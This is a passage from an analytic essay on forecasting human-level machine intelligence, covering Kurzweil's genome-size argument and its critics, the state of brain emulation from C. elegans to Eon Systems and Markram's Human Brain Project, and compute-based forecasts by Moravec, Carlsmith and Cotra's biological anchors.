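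Most of these objections are strong arguments against a plan to compute a brain from its DNA, which Kurzweil had not proposed. His claim was about the size of the brain's design, and the only objection that applies to it is that development adds information.

Myers developed that objection in his second reply. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding more, the size of the seed does not limit how complex the result can be. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must need very little information, though a perfect imitation of the processor would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

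The comparison works for what a person learns but less well for the design of the brain. Knowledge comes from outside, like a game that programmers wrote and someone loaded onto the machine, but nobody loads the layout of the cortex into an embryo. To support his claim that the surroundings supply part of the design, Myers needs to show where in the surroundings that part is.

### Novella's middle position

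Novella, writing on Skepticblog, gave Kurzweil more credit. He agreed that computer modelling of the brain was progressing well, and that people who assume steady progress often underestimate technologies that improve exponentially. He also noted that both sides agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining it. But he thought Kurzweil misunderstood how brains develop. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment, and Novella answered that there is no brain before that interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the language areas need to hear language.

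Kurzweil's second argument for the brain's simplicity was that it repeats the same structures. He said that the cerebellum contains about ten billion copies of a module made from four types of neuron, and that the cortex contains about a billion copies of a more complicated one. Novella replied that each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body, so "repeat a billion times" is not a full description. He allowed that Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the visual field. But he said researchers had made the most progress there because it was the easiest part, and that they had no idea how a pattern of connections stores a word and its meaning. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements but called each of its pyramidal neurons "as unique as a snowflake".

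### How a short description can produce a complicated brain

Kurzweil called his point an argument from information theory. The relevant branch of that theory measures the information in an object by the length of its shortest description. *Kolmogorov's Algorithmic Mutual Information Is Equivalent to Bayes' Law* (2019) defines this quantity, called Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the smallest input that makes a given machine produce the object and then stop. The first billion digits of pi look irregular and would fill a library, but a program of a few lines can calculate them all, so by this measure they contain very little information.

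The brain's connections may be similar. *Lost in translation* counts about 10¹⁴ bits in the brain before birth, at one bit for each synapse (a junction between neurons), against 6 × 10⁹ in the genome, and calls the difference an "information chasm". *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch between the wiring diagram and the genome at a factor of a million or more. Kurzweil had himself estimated a factor of a million. But the connections may have a much shorter description than a list of synapses. A 2016 commentary, *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, argues, much as Kurzweil does, that no object can be more complex than the program and data that build it, so a full map of the brain's connections must be hugely redundant.

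Biologists have a reasonable account of how this could work. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador contrasts mammals with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The worm's genome can specify every connection, while a mammal's contains rules that guide wiring during development. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, study the same idea in artificial neural networks, where a small network can generate the connection strengths of a much larger one.

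Applying rules mechanically adds nothing to the length of the shortest description, just as computing more digits of pi doesn't lengthen the program that computes them. Myers's seed argument is wrong on this point. Chance events during growth do add information, and they help make each neuron unique. But an engineer who wants a working brain, rather than a copy of a particular person's, can leave those details to chance.

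Myers has a better case on another point, which is that a description is only as short as its reader allows. A few lines are enough for pi because the computer already knows how to do arithmetic. The genome's reader is a living cell. If *K* stands for the length of the shortest description, then:

*K*(brain, read by a computer) ≤ *K*(brain, read by a cell) + *c*

*c* is the length of a program that simulates the cell on the computer, including its chemistry and whatever else the embryo needs. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are an estimate of the first term on the right, and he leaves out *c*.

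Mathematicians often ignore this constant, but their reasons for doing so don't apply well to the brain. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable choices of machine to change the answer by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of two programming languages, Lisp and Python, where the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough texts. However, people designed Lisp and Python to be easy to translate, and nobody designed cells that way. The brain's description also has a fixed length, so it can't grow until *c* becomes negligible.

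### What an engineer would have to add

Kurzweil's total already includes some of the cell's contribution, because the genome also encodes the proteins that read it. The egg supplies the first set of these proteins, along with chemical marks on the DNA. *Constructive connectomics* argues that the fertilised egg's information capacity largely limits the information that development can use to wire the brain. This supports a bound like Kurzweil's, but one based on the whole egg rather than its DNA alone.

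The laws of chemistry are also short to write down. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and simulating every molecule in a growing embryo is far beyond any computer. A practical simulation would need shortcuts, which can take a lot of information to specify. AlphaFold 2, a shortcut for protein folding alone, uses about 93 million learned numbers, which take up more space than Kurzweil allows for the whole brain.

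An engineer could avoid chemistry by writing a program that does what the brain does, but the genome's length would then guarantee nothing about the program's length. The program could be shorter, since evolution was under no particular pressure to keep the genome short, or longer, if cells easily do things that take a lot of code on a computer.

The brain's need for ordinary experience is a smaller problem for Kurzweil than Novella suggests. Children grow up in deserts, cities and fishing villages, and nearly all of them learn to see and speak, so the brain's design can't depend on very specific input. An engineer could supply this kind of general input with cameras, recordings and text, without having to design it. Ganapati reported that Kurzweil said a simulated brain would do nothing until someone trained it. Rennie found this admission infuriating and wrote that computers without suitable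 software "might as well be snow globes". But the rules by which a brain learns are part of its inherited design, so Kurzweil's estimate covers them. His million lines leave out what the brain learns by using those rules, and so describe something closer to a newborn than to a working adult.

So Kurzweil was probably right that the inherited design is far smaller than a list of the brain's connections. His estimate of a million lines of code is much less certain, because it leaves out *c*.

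### Finding the right million lines

Even if a million lines of code are enough, a hundred programmers could write them in under five years only if they already knew what to write. This estimate assumes that each programmer finishes ten lines per working day, or about 2,200 a year.

A file of 25 million bytes is one of 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of that length, a number with about 60 million digits. Nobody would search them at random, so how quickly people find the right one depends on how much each experiment narrows the choice, which can't be inferred from the file's length.

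Evolution found one such design, and *A critique of pure learning* says the search took hundreds of millions of years and "countless quadrillions of individuals". Engineers should be much faster, since they can examine finished brains and change a design on purpose. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil argued that technology develops far faster than living things evolve. This argument about speed is reasonable, but it does not depend on the size of the genome.

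In past projects, the length of the answer has had little to do with the time needed to find it. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that a certain family of equations has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The proof that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published more than 350 years later, in 1995, is about 130 pages long. The Human Genome Project had to read some three billion base pairs and took 13 years. Its answer was thousands of times longer than the proof, but the scientists knew how to get each part.

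Kurzweil used the genome project as a model for brain research because the project started slowly and then accelerated. Novella objected on Skepticblog that the last tenth of the project was no harder than the first, whereas understanding the brain might get harder as researchers go deeper. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later called this the "complexity brake". Novella's example was speech recognition, Kurzweil's field, where better tools had brought smaller and smaller gains in accuracy.

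The time needed depends heavily on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first 1% would take a year with today's tools, and the tools double in power every year. If each further 1% is a tenth harder than the one before, the whole job takes about 17 years. If each is ten times harder, the figure Novella used for illustration, it takes about 330 years. The tools improve at the same exponential rate in both cases, and the finished program could be a million lines long in either.

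Kurzweil's estimate does have some bearing on the date. If the design took a trillion lines of code, one programmer would need about 450 million years to write it by hand, which would be a good reason to expect a very long wait. A small design removes that reason, but it doesn't favour 2030 over 2080, because the right million lines are hard to find and the search could take until either date. Sceptics also infer too much from size when they cite the brain's 100 trillion connections as proof that human-level machines are far off.

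An argument of this kind supports a forecast only if it limits the time a task will take, not just the task's size. To estimate time from size, a forecaster needs the three figures that Myers found missing (the total work, the work already done and the rate of progress), all in the same unit. The planners of the genome project could count all three in base pairs. Kurzweil gave a total in lines of code, but nobody in 2010 could have said, even roughly, how many of those lines neuroscientists had worked out.

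## Judging a promise to simulate the brain by its milestones

Brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Progress towards it is easier to track because the builders have to complete several steps that outsiders can check. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds that an emulation must behave like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary omits.

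### Five steps and how far each has got

Most of these figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Step | What a finished step looks like | State in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Map the wiring | A corrected map of every neuron and synapse in one animal | Finished for the roundworm and the adult fruit fly; about 0.2% of a mouse brain, mostly uncorrected |
| Measure the parts | Known responses for each neuron and known strengths for each connection | Unfinished for every animal; recordings reach about half the worm's neurons and 1% of a mouse's |
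| Build the model | Equations that fit the measurements, with few guessed values | Whole-brain models of the worm and fly, with many guessed values |
| Run it | A program fast enough to test against behaviour | Fly-sized models run on one graphics chip; human-sized ones run only with very simplified neurons |
| Check it against the animal | Correct predictions in new situations, including after researchers switch off chosen neurons | No agreed test |

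To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, FlyWire (2024), has about 140,000 neurons and took 33 person-years to correct (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A newer map covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Unlike FlyWire, it includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body.

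In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched films, so the dataset links structure to activity in the same animal. A human sample of similar size is about a millionth of a brain, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

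Mapping brains is getting much cheaper. Each neuron, with its tracing corrected, cost about $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to map, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues think that, with newer software, correcting the tracing now costs about as much as the photography, at least for a cubic millimetre. If that holds for an entire mouse brain, the map might cost less than $1 billion.

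Measuring neural activity is harder to speed up. Researchers can take years to image preserved tissue, but they can record activity only in a living animal. One method makes active neurons glow and can follow a million mouse neurons at once, but it is usually too slow to detect individual electrical pulses. Electrodes can detect the pulses, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

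Mineault explains that a wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are, how long signals take to cross them or how readily each neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how to infer function from structure in small animals, then apply what they learn to larger brains. Nobody has shown that this will work, and any date for emulating a mouse or a human depends on whether it does.

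### The worm with 302 neurons

In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Four decades later, the field still has no accepted emulation of the worm.

White's map combined parts of five worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, so a lack of wiring diagrams no longer explains the delay. Recordings of neural activity are still limited. One of the largest sets covers about 60 moving worms for 16 minutes each, with about 150 neurons in the head recorded at fewer than two images a second.

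The wiring was also a poor guide to how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its developers had to infer many electrical properties from other species, and their model neurons sent commands to the body without receiving sensory signals back. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, adds this sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Also in 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds,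 but they don't count as emulations, because a network can make such predictions without copying the causes of the activity.

The forty years spent on the worm's 302 neurons do not show that the human brain's 86 billion will take forever. Few people have been working on the problem; Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to brain emulation. Researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and they had no method for identifying nearly every neuron in a living worm until 2021. Some of the difficulties are also specific to the worm. It bends constantly, which makes its neurons hard to track, and its tough skin keeps out the stains used to label molecules.

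The worm C. elegans shows that a complete wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Anyone who promises to emulate a larger brain from its wiring has to explain how they will get the measurements the diagram leaves out.

### The fly that was not uploaded

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. In its video, a virtual fly follows a taste towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined published models of the fly's brain, visual system and body.

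The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, is simple. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and each connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the team tuned by trial and error. The model still reproduced some of the brain circuits for feeding and grooming, so wiring alone can predict some of what a fly does.

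The video is much weaker evidence. Eon acknowledges that what the virtual fly sees has little effect on its behaviour, and that the team set by hand how strongly a few command neurons affect the body. The brain model steers the fly, but a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs.

Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released what they called a "digital sphinx", a simulated worm nervous system that controls a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they trained a network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so their wiring did not evolve for walking, and the walking must have come from the training. The sphinx shows that lifelike walking is no evidence of an accurate brain model, although it does not exactly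 copy the method of Eon, which set its connections by hand. It also suggests a simple check, scrambling the wiring to see whether the behaviour gets worse. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of Zanichelli's report, told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes a better test, asking whether Eon's model reproduced the brain activity that flies use to keep track of their heading. This patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, also responded to the claim by calling for agreed criteria for success. By September, members of the public were using the male fly's wiring to play video games. Mineault looked into the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of one demonstration said it had overtrained on a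 single music track and could not play others.

### Markram's ten years

The best-known promise to simulate a human brain came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In a TED talk in July 2009, he said, "We can do it within 10 years," and that if he succeeded, a hologram would give the talk in ten years (Markram, in *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*). Noah Hutton, who made a documentary about Markram's project, recalls in a transcript from Film Platform (2024) that every scientist he had found before then thought the deepest questions might take centuries.

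Markram was four years into the Blue Brain Project, a collaboration with IBM to simulate a small column of rat cortex. The model he described in the talk had about 10,000 neurons. To reach 86 billion in ten years, his team would have had to double the model's size every five months. Their main reconstruction, published in *Cell* in 2015, had about 31,000 neurons, which is fewer than two doublings in six years. Anyone who had worked out the required pace in 2009 could have seen well before 2019 that the forecast was failing.

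Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts that when an IBM team announced in November 2009 that it had simulated a cat's brain, Markram called the work a "hoax" and a "scam". He had a point, since a program can contain as many model neurons as a cat's brain without working like one. The same objection would apply to a simulation with 86 billion neurons.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two large research programmes, and the project began that October. Markram said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, which moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) gives the planned budget as €1.19 billion over ten years. Frégnac and Laurent wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain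 Project?* (2014) that scientists would still have to raise about half of the budget from national governments and other sources.

The project's leaders then decided to drop its research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists signed the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), and more than 750 had signed by September. They wrote that the project's "overly narrow approach" created a significant risk that it would miss its goals. They asked for an independent review and pledged to boycott the partner funding if the Commission did not act.

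Frégnac and Laurent argued against the plan on scientific grounds. They said there was no detailed map of the brain's connections to constrain a simulation, and the project had no biological hypotheses to test with it. Markram's supporters pointed out that biologists had also doubted the Human Genome Project. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technological problems, and that neither was true of the Human Brain Project.

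An independent committee largely agreed with the critics. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that the committee wanted the directors to break the proposed simulation into smaller, better-defined goals. The board had already voted to replace the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with a larger body. Over the following years, the project shifted more effort to shared tools and data, which it combined in an online platform called EBRAINS.

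When the project ended in September 2023, there was no simulation of a whole human brain. Its final brochure, the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, reports a total of €607 million, 155 institutions in 19 countries and more than 3,000 publications. The EU had paid €406 million of the total, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which also describes the main results:

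- an atlas of about 200 brain structures, which helped researchers identify six new regions of the prefrontal cortex
- a model of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses
- a trial with 356 patients to test whether personalised brain models can improve surgery for epilepsy

These are useful results, and some neuroscientists defend the project on that basis. John Ngai, who directs the US government's BRAIN Initiative, thinks it is reasonable for large projects to gather data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Yves Frégnac, who criticised the project in 2014 but remained a member, told the magazine, "I see bits of the brain." Ngai may be right that the research programme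 was worth the money, but Markram's forecast still failed, however useful the atlas is.

Markram's 2009 forecast did not depend on the EU's money or on his leading an EU project, since neither existed yet. It can therefore be judged fairly even though he lost control of the project after two years and the project received only about half its planned budget. Even the full budget could hardly have paid for the missing measurements. Ten years later, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain alone would cost several times the planned budget.

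### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a general reason to expect such delays in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. This "complexity brake" slows understanding even when computers keep improving exponentially. They thought the brain was an especially hard case, because evolution had refined each of its structures for a particular purpose. They expected that at the end of the century people would still be wondering whether the singularity was near, using Kurzweil's term for runaway growth in machine intelligence.

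Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He used his genome argument to deny that evolution could have designed each circuit separately. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", the habit of dwelling on the next obstacle and forgetting how quickly tools improve. He argued that individual projects are unpredictable but the overall trend in information technology is smooth.

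Work since 2011 supports each side on different steps. The cost of producing a corrected tracing of a neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm map, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. This is the kind of acceleration Kurzweil expected. But the worm is also evidence for the brake, because once researchers had its wiring, they found that they also needed to know about chemical signals outside the synapses. A 2023 study identified 461 pairings between signalling molecules and the receptors they activate. Kurzweil's reply about the genome doesn't address this difficulty, since a short design doesn't make a brain easy to measure.

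Neither essay could establish how long emulation would take. Predicting a date from a trend in tools and a general tendency towards complexity requires measuring how much one offsets the other, and this differs from step to step. A forecaster who extends the falling cost of maps to the whole project assumes that measurement will speed up at the same rate, and so far it has not.

### What to ask of the next promise

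The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. The Human Brain Project's history suggests four things a funder should ask for before believing a date like this.

Eon could give dates for intermediate milestones, such as how much of a mouse's wiring it expects to have mapped and corrected by March 2027. The largest mapping efforts that Zanichelli and colleagues describe aim to cover 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. If neither Eon nor anyone else has mapped much more than that a year before the deadline, the forecast is unlikely to come true.

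One milestone to look for is a validation test fixed in advance. For example, the builders might agree to predict how an animal's behaviour will change when other scientists switch off fifty randomly chosen neurons, and to predict it better than the same model with scrambled wiring does. The company Eon says it is drafting a framework for measuring how faithful an emulation is. The framework would be more convincing if outsiders chose the neurons and ran the test.

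Success on a smaller brain is also a reasonable condition. It needn't be the worm's, because the fly's may be easier to simulate in some respects. But no simulation of either has passed a test of this kind, and a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. A company that skips the smaller animal should explain which of the problems in simulating it will disappear in the larger one.

The budget should also match the steps. A large total means little if most of it pays for computers while the missing measurements go unfunded. By the Wellcome Trust's estimate, the map alone in Eon's plan would cost billions of dollars, and even with much cheaper correction it would cost hundreds of millions. Measuring how the neurons behave would add to that.

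These conditions make it unlikely that Eon will emulate a mouse by early 2028, but they don't rule out human brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it "likely a few decades away", and falling mapping costs make that far more plausible than it was in 2009.

### A failed route and an open date

Brain simulation is one route to human-level machine intelligence, but the AI systems of 2026 gained their abilities by a different one. Developers trained them on huge amounts of text and other data, then on tasks with feedback, without a map of anyone's brain. Their artificial neural networks do borrow the idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections, but that idea dates from the 1940s and did not come from brain scans. Some people interested in emulation now treat it as separate from the race to AGI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for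 the AI transition?* asks whether emulations could help reduce the risks of the transition to advanced AI.

The failure of Markram's project should therefore have changed a forecast only to the extent that it relied on brain emulation. Suppose that in 2009 someone gave HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, with 15 points from emulation and 5 from all other methods combined. By 2023 the 15 points would have been almost gone, leaving about 5%. Progress in language models might then have raised the other 5 points to 25, making the forecaster more confident than in 2009 even though the original argument had failed.

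Sceptics who relied on the complexity brake also assumed that progress in machine intelligence depends on understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves held that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They may still be right about the remaining steps, since HLMI has not arrived. But machines now write programs and prove theorems although nobody understands in detail how people do either, so slow progress in neuroscience is a much weaker reason to expect a late date. If a language model wins Kurzweil his bet with Kapor by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date, but not for predicting that reverse-engineering the brain would be the way to get there.

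## Testing a date drawn from the brain's computing power

Forecasters can also use the brain, without copying it, to judge how much computing power HLMI needs. They estimate how much computation a brain does, project when people will be able to afford a machine that does as much, and forecast HLMI for that year. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both published forecasts of this kind in the late 1990s.

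### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based an estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs could already do some of the same work. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. A program needed roughly 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

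His paper from the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, extended past trends to predict that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. He expected matching people to take longer, and predicted in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with such computers would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. In 1999, he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second each and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, quotes this calculation. Kurzweil expected affordable hardware with that capacity by 2020 and the software about a decade later.

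The hardware Moravec predicted arrived roughly on time. By 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching Kurzweil's figure would have taken about 200 of these chips, or $2 million. But no machine in 2020 could do most of the work that people do. Both men knew that someone would also have to create the software, and they argued separately that this would not take much longer. A forecaster can therefore be right about the hardware and still be wrong by decades about when HLMI will arrive.

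### Estimating the brain's computation

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s).

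His main method is to multiply the number of synapses by how often signals reach them, and then by the computation needed to reproduce each signal's effect. The table combines the lowest and highest values that he discusses:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 100 |
| FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal | 1 | 1,000 |
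| **FLOP/s for the whole brain** | **10¹³** | **10²⁰** |

People have defended each value, yet the results differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith thinks 100 signals a second is too many, because sending signals uses energy. One study he cites calculated that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 signals a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

The amount of computation each signal requires is harder to settle. The value of 1 assumes that a signal is a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage. The value of 1,000 comes from Kurzweil, who in 2005 allowed for complicated interactions in the branches where neurons receive signals. If every molecule mattered, matching the brain would take about 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found that the experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some wanted evidence that a simple model needs more detail,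 while others wanted evidence that a model can leave out any of the biology.

Carlsmith also considered three other methods:

- **Scaling up from a part.** This is what Moravec did. When Carlsmith scaled up newer neural-network models of retinal cells, he got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, from the same organ that gave Moravec 10¹⁴. He considers this weak evidence, since the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.
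- **Physical limits.** Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 10²² bits a second.
- **Communication.** AI Impacts compared how fast brains and computers move information internally, and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for matching the human brain's performance on tasks. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers, and they all assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

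They are also estimates of what is enough, not of the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Developers now create most AI software by training it, which takes much more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition program uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, and training it took a billion times as much. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when someone could afford to train a capable enough system.

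Her 2020 report forecasts "transformative AI", which she defines by its effect on the economy. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that it would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Such AI might arrive before or after HLMI.

Cotra's model first estimates how much computation the training would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Two of them mark the extremes:

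- The lowest anchor is the computation that one brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The highest anchor is the computation that all animals with neurons have done in the course of evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes it as the model's upper bound.

The anchors between these are based on training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. Their size depends heavily on how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well. Suppose the network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 22 trillion training examples, which a commenter on Cotra's 2022 post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives as the median in Cotra's report. Training then takes about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if each example lasts a second, and about 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts a year.

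The model then projects three trends. Computation gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, and better algorithms reduce the amount they need. For each year, Cotra worked out how likely it was that developers could afford the training under each anchor, and averaged the results according to how plausible she found each anchor:

P(affordable by year *t*) = Σ *w* × P(computation needed in year *t* ≤ computation affordable in year *t*)

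Here *w* is an anchor's weight, and the weights add up to 1. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* notes that the model also allows some probability that no amount of computation would be enough with current ideas.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own overall median in 2020 was about 2050, though she later wrote that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on a different day.

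By August 2022 Cotra's median had moved to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that systems could learn from short tasks, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In February 2026, another Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, guessed that her dates were "probably even shorter now".

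### How far an error moves the date

If affordable computation grows by a factor of *g* each year, then *k* factors of ten take *k* ÷ log₁₀ *g* years. The effect of an error in the brain estimate therefore depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in affordable computation | One factor of ten | Four factors of ten | Twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 6.6 years | 27 years | 80 years |
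| 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 5 times a year | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| 12 times a year | 0.9 years | 3.7 years | 11 years |

Carlsmith finds it plausible that matching the brain takes anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandfold range. If computation doubles every two years, using the high figure instead of the low one makes the forecast date about 27 years later. If computation grows fivefold each year, the difference is less than six years.

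In Cotra's model, developers had to increase computing power roughly a trillion-fold from the level of the largest AI systems of 2020. They would reach that target by 2050 if computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, and by 2031 if it grew by a factor of 12. A forecaster with exactly the right figure for the brain could therefore still miss the date by about two decades by misjudging growth.

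Fast growth makes the brain estimate matter less, but only while that growth lasts. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, expects that developers can sustain the current pace until around 2030. After that, the data centres for each new generation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If growth then slowed to a doubling every two years, each remaining tenfold increase would again take 6.6 years.

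### Which inputs were wrong

Crox updated a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's work to include AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's original model predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy around 2040. Crox replaced its growth rates with figures from the research group Epoch AI.

The model had assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers calculate effective compute by multiplying the computation used in training by the gain from better algorithms. By Epoch's figures, training computation was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year.

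*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs one by one. Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and the price of computation, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. They did not account for developers also running each training job for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% or so they expected. In total, the post reports 10.7-fold growth against an expected 3.6-fold. It also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation, so the expected total may be a mistake, and Crox's figure of 2.5-fold seems safer.

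Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two and a half years, because researchers could work directly on improving their score on a narrow test but had no way to measure progress towards transformative AI.

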